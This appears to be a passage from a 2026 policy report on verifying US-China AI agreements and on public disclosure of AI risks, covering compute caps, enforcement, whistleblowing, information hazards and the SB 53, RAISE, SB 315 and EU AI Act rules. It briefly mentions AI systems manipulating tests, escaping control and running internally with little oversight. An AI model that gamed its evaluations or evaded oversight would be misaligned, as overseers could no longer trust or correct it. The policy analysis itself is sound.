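Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on several warning signs instead of a single number. Her examples include AI systems doing more AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in the use of chips. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause certain work.

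This description better matches what people fear, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors could probably measure growth in chip use, but that is the sign least closely connected with danger. Companies hold most of the evidence for the other signs. Governments would then have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up, and rival governments could easily disagree.

### Weapons and mobile devices

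Harack and colleagues expect that even with five years of serious effort, the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

A weapon can move, and an inspector who examines its software closely may learn how to defeat the weapon. Verification is also harder when the technology has civilian uses. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft in the interwar talks because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended. Drones raise much the same problem.

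Proving that an army lacks a capability is even harder. An army could easily show inspectors a drone that waits for a human's approval before it fires. To verify a rule like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, inspectors would need evidence that none of the army's drones can fire without approval, including any they have never seen.

Harack and colleagues would rather limit the sources of military power than the weapons themselves, as one might limit coal and steel instead of tanks. For AI this means checking which models developers train in data centres before anyone installs them in weapons. The approach should work best for large models, because a small model that steers a drone may need too little training for inspectors to notice.

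States could also accept a rule without anyone checking compliance. Harack and colleagues say that the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Armies that expect AI to decide battles will probably see secret violations of an AI agreement as a serious threat.

### From a suspicious finding to a penalty

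Good instruments can still produce doubtful findings when few sites are breaking the rules. Even a fairly accurate check will then flag mostly compliant sites, as in the earlier example of satellite analysts looking for secret data centres.

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier could respond to such findings by first asking for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, and then investigating the suspicious site more closely. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive access, and might eventually read the developer's code. In extreme cases, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters. The parties could also impose partial penalties, so that a state couldn't build up a serious violation from several ambiguous ones.

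Letting the verifier read the prover's code would break the confidentiality that led the prover to accept inspections. It would also give the verifier a motive to accuse the prover, since an accusation might give it access to a rival's algorithms.

The bigger problem with these steps is time. Nuclear inspectors plan around breakout time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb. At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s passes the MIRI cap in about seven hours. If a commission spent 30 days on questions and 45 days on an investigation, the site could perform

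10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.5 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP,

or 260 times the cap. At large sites, then, the pause would have to come first and the questions afterwards.

This would be expensive for honest companies, but perhaps not prohibitively. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, switching off 100,000 of them would cost about $5 million a day, and switching off OpenAI's whole fleet, which Epoch AI put at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would cost about $80 million a day. A government might accept a pause at one site on weak evidence, but it would want much stronger evidence before stopping an entire company. If the prover refused to switch anything off, the finding would no longer be ambiguous.

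Somebody must then decide whether a violation took place. Neither the MIRI draft's two-member council nor the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, could condemn either country without its consent. In practice, each government would decide for itself whether the other had violated the agreement.

Whoever detects a violation would also have to decide whether to blame the company or the state. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud providers and host governments should have a duty to report violations on their own territory, so that failing to report one would suggest complicity. But a government with weak regulators would look the same as one that had deliberately ignored the violation.

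The possible penalties for a violation include economic sanctions, export controls, the loss of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or military attacks. The injured state could also stop complying. Two cooperating superpowers could harm a small country with most of these penalties, but when one superpower punishes the other, nearly every option also harms the punisher. It may be easiest for the injured superpower to stop complying, but that also ends the agreement.

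The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank critical of arms control, claims that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF treaty offers some support for this, since it lasted another five years after the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it. Barnett replies that leaders who feared AI enough to restrict their own developers would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. That seems reasonable for the leaders who sign, but their successors may fear AI less or may want to protect other dealings with the violator.

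### Who could misuse the monitoring?

A verifier can rerun customers' requests only if the data centre keeps them. Some will contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies currently let customers choose to have nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could delete requests after a few days, keep them encrypted in the customer's own country, or let large customers store their own. The cost is around 0.01% of the cost of processing the data. But deleting requests quickly would prevent inspectors from returning months later with better tests, which is one reason to store them.

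These protections mainly restrain the foreign verifier. A government could use the same records against its own citizens, and the rival government would have little reason to object. Interviews raise a similar worry. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors might help inspectors but would be easy to abuse.

Better algorithms make it hard to keep the proposed limit on monitoring, which would cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months and leave most people alone. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and about 46 if they became six times as efficient each year. Governments would then have to monitor many more people or let the agreement weaken. Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests someone is spreading a training run over many small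 sites.

He also recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from the cloud. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but a few cloud companies, and the governments that regulate them, would gain more control over who can use advanced AI.

### Can rivals make a deal without trust?

Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China can cooperate without trusting each other. They don't need to agree about privacy, censorship or the values that AI should serve, because neither gains if AI systems escape control or help someone build a biological weapon. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks an agreement only has to make cheating detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

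Friedman, writing about Plan A, argues that verification can show whether a state is keeping a bargain but can't make the bargain attractive. The American and Chinese governments would still disagree about who keeps the technological lead and who gets the latest research. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which might please Beijing but would be very hard for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead might please Washington but would be very hard for Beijing to accept. He also argues that the checks would require trust, since both sides would have to rely on the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes.

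Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model partly supports Wagman. If inspections revealed no military secrets, the two states in the model could always reach some deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Both would save the cost of an arms race, and they could divide the savings so that each was better off.

In the model, however, arming is only a cost. Frontier AI also earns money and may lead to new medicines, so a state that holds back gives up those benefits. If its leaders value them more than they fear the race, there may be no savings to divide, and Friedman is right. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think the race is. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that, with nuclear weapons, both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

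Plan A assumes that Chinese leaders will come to see the danger. Friedman thinks they may understand the argument and still prefer less capable AI under their own control. By his account, Plan A's own forecasts put its chance of happening at 3–15%, depending on the author, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at 48%. He also points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of the chip industry, would want something in return for cooperating.

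The timetable is also a weak point, because the scenario moves from prototypes to nearly complete accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring is either not started or not on track.

Politics can move faster than the development of monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to relatively quick international cooperation. Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that changes of leadership or unrest at home can also open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. If such an opening came before the devices were ready, Barnett's last resort is for states to disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. Everyone would lose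 access to existing AI as well. If the opening came too late, hidden chips and better algorithms might already have made the cap useless.

Barnett thinks a government could reverse its refusal of inspections, but that algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring devices now, while the cost is fairly low.

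Friedman also supports research on verification. He would begin with reciprocal notifications, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres, with concessions that either side could reverse. These steps would be useful even if no larger agreement followed, and they would give some evidence about who is right. If the United States and China can't agree to let inspectors into a few commercial data centres, better sensors alone are unlikely to get inspectors into military ones.

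## Why should the public be told about AI development and its risks?

A treaty's inspectors need not tell the public anything, so whether citizens have their own claim to know about AI development is a separate question. Most people who believe citizens have this claim want information about risk, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which tests its developer ran, and what has gone wrong so far. Few ask for technical details, such as the model's weights or training methods. The objections to publishing those details are much stronger than to publishing information about risk.

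### The 2024 letter from AI company employees

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

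The signatories wrote that AI companies know a lot about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees could have disclosed it, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, had refused such an agreement when he left OpenAI. Quartz reported that he accepted the loss of his equity so that he could criticise the company openly.

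The letter asked companies not to punish or forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff raise concerns in public. It also asked them not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first if one existed.

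OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. The company added that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. That is a good reason to stop employees from leaking a model's design, but not to stop them from telling a regulator that the company skipped a safety test.

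The letter only asked companies to let willing employees speak. A public right to know would go further by requiring someone to inform the public even if no employee came forward.

### People who did not choose the risk

The moral argument for the public's right to know is older than modern AI. In *Silent Spring* (1962), her book about pesticides, Rachel Carson quoted the French biologist Jean Rostand: "The obligation to endure gives us the right to know." The argument is that anyone who exposes people to a serious risk they did not accept and cannot avoid owes them information about it. This applies to AI companies because they are exposing everyone to such a risk, including people who never use AI.

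People disagree most about whether the risk is serious. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington state's public affairs broadcaster TVW, MIRI's Aaron Scher repeated the MIRI draft's 10% estimate of extinction risk, which he described as the median view in a survey of AI researchers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. But companies could owe the public some information even if LeCun is right. For example, a company that finds its model giving working instructions for a nerve agent has discovered a specific and unfamiliar danger. This differs from the risk of a car collision, which drivers don't have to explain to every pedestrian because it is small and familiar.

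Another difficulty is that most people could use the information only politically, by voting or protesting. They could not move away from AI as a family can move away from a leaking chemical plant. Some organisations could protect themselves. For example, a hospital might disconnect old equipment before a wave of AI cyberattacks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA might screen their orders more strictly. People still seem entitled to a plain statement of the danger, as a patient is entitled to a diagnosis when no treatment exists, but this argument gives most people no claim to the test data behind the statement.

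Telling people about a danger may also frighten them needlessly. Some sceptics cited by TVW say that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. False alarms make people less likely to believe the next warning. But secrecy has not kept people calm. In an October 2026 poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Better information might raise or lower that number. Information would be more likely to help if developers published what a test found and how confident the testers were, instead of only calling a model safe or dangerous.

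### Governing what outsiders cannot see

Four months after the letter, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball made a democratic argument for disclosure in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), though they still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. They noted that every frontier company said AI policy should be set democratically. They argued that citizens cannot deliberate about AI if they, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building, so companies that mean what they say about democracy should tell the public more. Otherwise, they warned, an uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones.

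The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* raises the same concern about political leaders, who may know too little about AI to write good policy. Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, adds a reason for companies to support disclosure. He argues that opaque mortgage investments helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, after which lawmakers imposed reforms that many in the industry thought excessive. AI companies that withhold information from the public may face a similar backlash. The example gives this argument some support, but lawmakers were also responding to enormous losses, and they might have acted just as forcefully had the public understood the investments beforehand.

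Voters can't judge whether officials responded well to a warning about AI if they never learn that there was one. That is a reason not to leave all knowledge of AI risks to elected representatives and officials, as citizens already do with military secrets. TVW reports that AI developers voluntarily let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, so part of the government can see more than the public does, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. The democratic argument therefore supports publishing the facts on which a law would depend, such as what models can do and which safeguards have failed. Voters have much less need to know how a model works inside.

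The US government made a similar distinction between what to publish and what to withhold in August 1945. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the physicist Henry Smyth's account of the atomic bomb project. Smyth wrote that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and could exercise that responsibility wisely only if they were informed. His report explained the physics and organisation of the project but left out how to build the bomb. Soviet publishers soon printed a translation, so the report also informed a rival country despite its omissions.

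Smyth hoped that engineers and scientists would read the report and explain it to everyone else, since he didn't expect the average citizen to follow the physics. Having experts explain disclosures is also the best answer to the complaint that nobody reads them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that transparency can overwhelm people with unsorted information without giving them better reason to trust an institution. Kwon proposes detailed reports for experts and plain summaries for everyone else, much as companies do for investors. Journalists and university researchers could then check the summaries against the reports, which they can't do if a company publishes only the summary.

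### Companies that mark their own work

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it. That company earns money by releasing the model and may lose money if its staff find a serious danger. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own model unless someone independent can check it.

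A company's findings can be right despite its conflict of interest, and companies do publish some unwelcome ones. Transformer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were close to helping non-experts create biological weapons. But the incentives can also push a company to exaggerate risks, because a frightening model may impress investors and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more. An independent check would be useful whether a company understates the risks or exaggerates them.

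Outside scrutiny is valuable even when everyone involved is honest, because honest experts overlook mistakes. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting government agencies decode them. The National Security Agency designed it in secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined a device that used the same system and found that the code protecting the government's access had only 65,536 possible values. A computer could try them all, so users could keep the encryption but block the government's access.

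Kokotajlo and Ball similarly compare publishing a model's intended goals to publishing software code, which tends to make the code more secure. But people don't always examine published code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in publicly available code that protected much of the web, was there for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Publication helps when someone capable has the time and a reason to read what is published.

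Transformer suggests that outside experts might have noticed that an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, but nobody can know whether they would have. It also gives a stronger example, in which an independent analyst examined the biological-weapons tests that OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Because OpenAI had published the tests, someone outside the company could discover that they were inconclusive.

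### Tests a company would rather not run

A duty to publish bad results could discourage companies from looking for them. Suppose that testing a model is worth $10 million to its developer, because staff can fix problems early, and that publishing a bad result would cost it $100 million. If p is the chance of a bad result, testing pays only when

p × $100 million < $10 million,

which means that p is below 10%. The company would test the models it expected to pass and leave the most worrying ones alone.

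The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a disclosure rule can discourage testing even when testing is free. Without a rule, buyers may assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller has reason to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, a silent seller can credibly claim that it never tested. The model applies best when customers pay attention and draw sensible conclusions, which most chatbot users may not do.

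Governments could largely remove the incentive to skip tests by requiring developers to run them as well as publish the results. A less demanding rule would require each developer to list the standard tests it had not run. A company could still run a weak version of a test and report a reassuring result, so the public would also need to know how the company ran the test. Developers could have a short period to fix a dangerous flaw before they describe it publicly, provided the delay doesn't leave people exposed to a harm they could avoid if they knew about the flaw.

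### Power that nobody outside can see

Kokotajlo and Ball worried that a company could build world-changing AI almost entirely in secret, with only its staff and perhaps a few senior officials knowing it existed. If the AI gave its owners great power over everyone else, the public would have no chance to object until the owners had used that power. Kokotajlo and Ball considered this inconsistent with a republican form of government, in which those in power are supposed to answer to citizens. Companies should therefore have to announce what their most capable systems can do, including systems that nobody outside the company can use.

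Unlike some arguments for disclosure, this one doesn't depend on fear that AI will escape human control, so someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still want to know what a handful of executives are building. LeCun also told an audience that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", since AI will influence most of the information people receive.

Announcing an unusually capable model gives legislators, courts and competitors a chance to react, but it doesn't itself take power away from anyone. Some of the reactions could also be bad. For example, a government might seize the model for its own secret use. Governments are also unlikely to announce their own military systems, so disclosure may be weakest where power is most concentrated.

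A company's account of its system could also be false. The company might publish principles for its model to follow while training the model to favour the company's owners. The methods described earlier for checking training runs could help show that the company used the published principles.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Kokotajlo and Ball wanted to reveal dangers without revealing how to build the systems. They made four proposals, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

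1. When a company first sees a major new capability in a model, it should tell the public, even if the model is still in development. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability.
2. Companies should publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
3. Companies should publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. They could black out sensitive passages, and regulators would not have to approve the cases.
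4. The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks, using the final version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

The proposal to announce new capabilities is the most novel, but it has two gaps. Each company's own safety plan would determine what counts as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce. Kokotajlo and Ball would also let a government institute make the announcement without naming the company. Because there are only a few frontier developers, competitors might still guess which company it was, but the public could not be sure whom to hold responsible.

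Companies can tell the public what their models can do without revealing trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know how to do something, and they can't learn how to train a model from the fact that it can find flaws in banking software. Redacted safety cases are harder to judge, since a company could black out embarrassing passages and call them commercially sensitive. An independent reader with access to the full version would have to decide whether the redactions were justified.

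The danger that information will help criminals is more serious. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave that name to the risks of spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A full record of a test of whether a model will help make biological weapons might contain the instructions that the testers hoped the model would refuse to give. A criminal who learns only that a model failed the test knows which model to try, but if the developer has not released it, this is of little use to anyone without a copy.

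| Information | How it could help the public | What a rival or criminal could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous ability | People can prepare and debate limits | Knowledge that the ability is possible |
| The test method and overall score | Experts can judge whether the test was any good | Usually little, though a developer could train a model to pass |
| Full answers to a biological-weapons test | Specialists can check the score | Possibly instructions for a weapon |
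| Training methods and code | Researchers can look for flaws | Help in building a similar model |
| Model weights | Anyone can test the model | The ability to run it without safeguards |

Even the fact in the top row can affect a race between companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of teams that compete to develop powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grew when teams knew more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is an argument against announcing new capabilities. But AI companies already study each other's products and hire each other's staff, so the public might learn much more from an announcement than competitors would. Under an agreement that slows everyone down when a dangerous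 capability appears, the same information could lead to restraint instead of a race.

Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that sharing code and scientific insights could intensify a race to develop AI, but thought it would be good to let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower form of disclosure that excludes the general public. Developers would tell only governments about their training runs, methods and planned applications. They would share safety test results and information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers that also contributed information. Kolt and colleagues concede that these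 two kinds of information overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure that also makes the model more useful.

This arrangement would address much of the argument for outside scrutiny, since qualified people could find errors with less risk of leaks. It would leave the moral and democratic arguments unaddressed, because people exposed to the risk would still learn nothing unless a recipient told them, and voters would be relying on institutions that many of them distrust. A public summary of each report could partly address these objections without exposing the methods that Kolt and colleagues reserve for governments.

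### What opinion polls show

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and this result is fairly stable across polls with different wording. Pew Research Center (2026) asked for people's views in February, and *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) gives Pew's sample size. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In March, Quinnipiac University asked instead whether the pace had surprised people (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey about superintelligence by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

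| Source and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 US adults | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | Too quickly 63%, about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 US adults | Is AI development moving faster than you expected, not as fast, or about as fast? | Faster 51%, about as fast 38%, not as fast 8% |
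| Ortutay and Sanders, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Mousicos, end of September | 1,000 registered US voters | Whether companies should build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures are almost identical, but only Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. Among people who gave Pew a definite view, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Opinion may have changed between February and September, or unsure people may have chosen "about right" when they couldn't answer "not sure". Both polls that reported results by party found concern among both Democrats and Republicans. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly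 in late May. The gap between the parties was wider in September, when about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that development was too fast.

The answers also depend on whether pollsters mention China. In December 2025, eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters polled by Fox News chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). But many people want both when they don't have to choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

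None of these poll results shows that people want AI developers to publish their safety tests. The closest evidence is a Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 12% thought they were. Many respondents may have been thinking of a bank or an employer that uses AI rather than a laboratory that trains it. Pew also found, according to The Next Web, that 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. This distrust makes it harder to argue that the public would be content to leave the information with officials and developers.

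### Where a legal right might come from

Existing law recognises parts of a right to know, mostly for information about pollution or information that governments hold. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, concluded in 2011 that this freedom includes access to information held by public bodies, and that governments should publish information of public interest without waiting for a request. A citizen could therefore argue that a government institute should release its safety tests of a commercial AI model.

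Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments can restrict the public's right to government information by law when necessary for reasons such as protecting national security or other people's rights. The right also gives citizens little access to what companies know, because the UN Human Rights Committee extends it to private bodies only when they carry out public functions. The United States ratified the covenant but declared that its main articles have no direct force in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

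The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty with members mainly in Europe and Central Asia, gives people stronger rights to environmental information. Anyone can request it from a public authority without giving a reason. If human activity or a natural event creates an imminent threat to health or the environment, a public authority must immediately give the people who may be affected any information it holds that could help them protect themselves.

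The convention clearly covers some effects of AI, such as emissions from a data centre's generators. A court might also read it as requiring an immediate warning if a government institute discovered that people were using a widely available model to make a dangerous pathogen, because that would be an imminent threat to health from human activity. The possible arrival of superintelligence in ten years would be much harder to call "imminent". The duty to warn also applies only to information that a public authority already has, and the authority may be able to withhold it to protect national defence, public security, intellectual property or commercial confidentiality.

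Authorities must interpret these exemptions narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. They also can't use commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. This is a useful model for AI because it lets a factory keep its process secret while the public learns what it emits. For an AI company, the equivalent of emissions might be the harm its systems cause outside the laboratory. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the convention.

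American law gives people a right to know about dangerous chemicals. In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, a leak from one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires companies to tell local emergency services which hazardous chemicals they store above certain quantities and to report dangerous releases immediately. In many industries, companies must also publish how much toxic waste they release each year.

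The 1986 law places these duties directly on companies but allows for trade secrets. A company that can justify the secrecy may withhold a chemical's exact name, but it must still describe the general type, and people can still find out about its health effects. A doctor treating a patient in an emergency can demand the exact name. An AI law could similarly require companies to state publicly that a model has a dangerous ability and to give fuller details to the specialists who have to respond. The existing law applies only to chemicals. Under it, a data centre may have to report the diesel for its generators and the acid in its backup batteries, but not the model running inside.

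European judges have derived a right to warnings from other human rights. *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) was brought by forty women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory where a 1976 accident had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. The European Court of Human Rights held that, because the women lived near a specific danger, Italy had violated their right to private and family life by failing to give them essential information about the risk of staying. The court did not accept that freedom of expression itself required Italy to collect and publish the information.

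A European government that knew a model threatened people's lives and said nothing might be in a similar position. But the risks of AI may affect everyone, and the court has been cautious about such cases. In a 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland, it rejected four women's complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough, though it accepted their association's complaint. The court also has no power over the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

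*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people in 1993. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court found a violation of the right to life and stressed the public's right to information about dangerous activities. It added that warning the residents would not have excused the authorities unless they had also taken practical measures, such as installing a system to extract the gas.

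## What must AI developers disclose today, and does disclosure change conduct?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions, and the European Union has separate rules. Under all of these rules, the public mostly gets a company's own summary of its safety work. Companies report incidents to officials in confidence, along with most of what they must disclose about models they don't release.

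### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That is 100 times the MIRI draft's cap. Any developer that releases such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do about it and how they protect unreleased weights. With each release, they must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

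The law requires each company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a vague framework is easy to comply with, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also redact trade secrets and anything that threatens security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

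Under the revenue test, a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train the world's most capable model and have to disclose only the basic facts to the public. The compute test will cover more developers over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm adds that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

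The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes most of the same requirements from 1 January 2027. It also makes large developers file a statement of who owns them, and lets a new state office add reporting rules. The final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

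Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the requirement a first for an American state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the company can't tie the fee to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

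Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor checks only whether the company obeyed the law's disclosure rules and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass while training a dangerous model. The attorney general has a right to see the audit report, but even then the company can redact it.

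The EU sets a lower compute threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta did not. Signatories send the AI Office their full safety framework and a risk report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

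| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
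| The public gets | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Same, and a list of large developers | Same as New York, and a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; some summaries of safety documents |
| Only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same | Full safety documents; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
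| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff who tell officials or managers | No new protection | Much like California | Protects workers who report breaches, and in some cases those who go public |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a private company to disclose its accounts. Moini argues in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that American securities law should make the largest AI companies publish audited accounts and major contracts, even if they never list on a stock exchange. Moini accepts that this would not be a safety regime.

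### Models that never leave the company

The three state laws require a public report when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to third parties. A company could use a model for a year to write code and do AI research without publishing anything about it. Kierans and colleagues warned of this in 2025, citing an analysis suggesting that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods, with less and less human oversight and out of regulators' sight.

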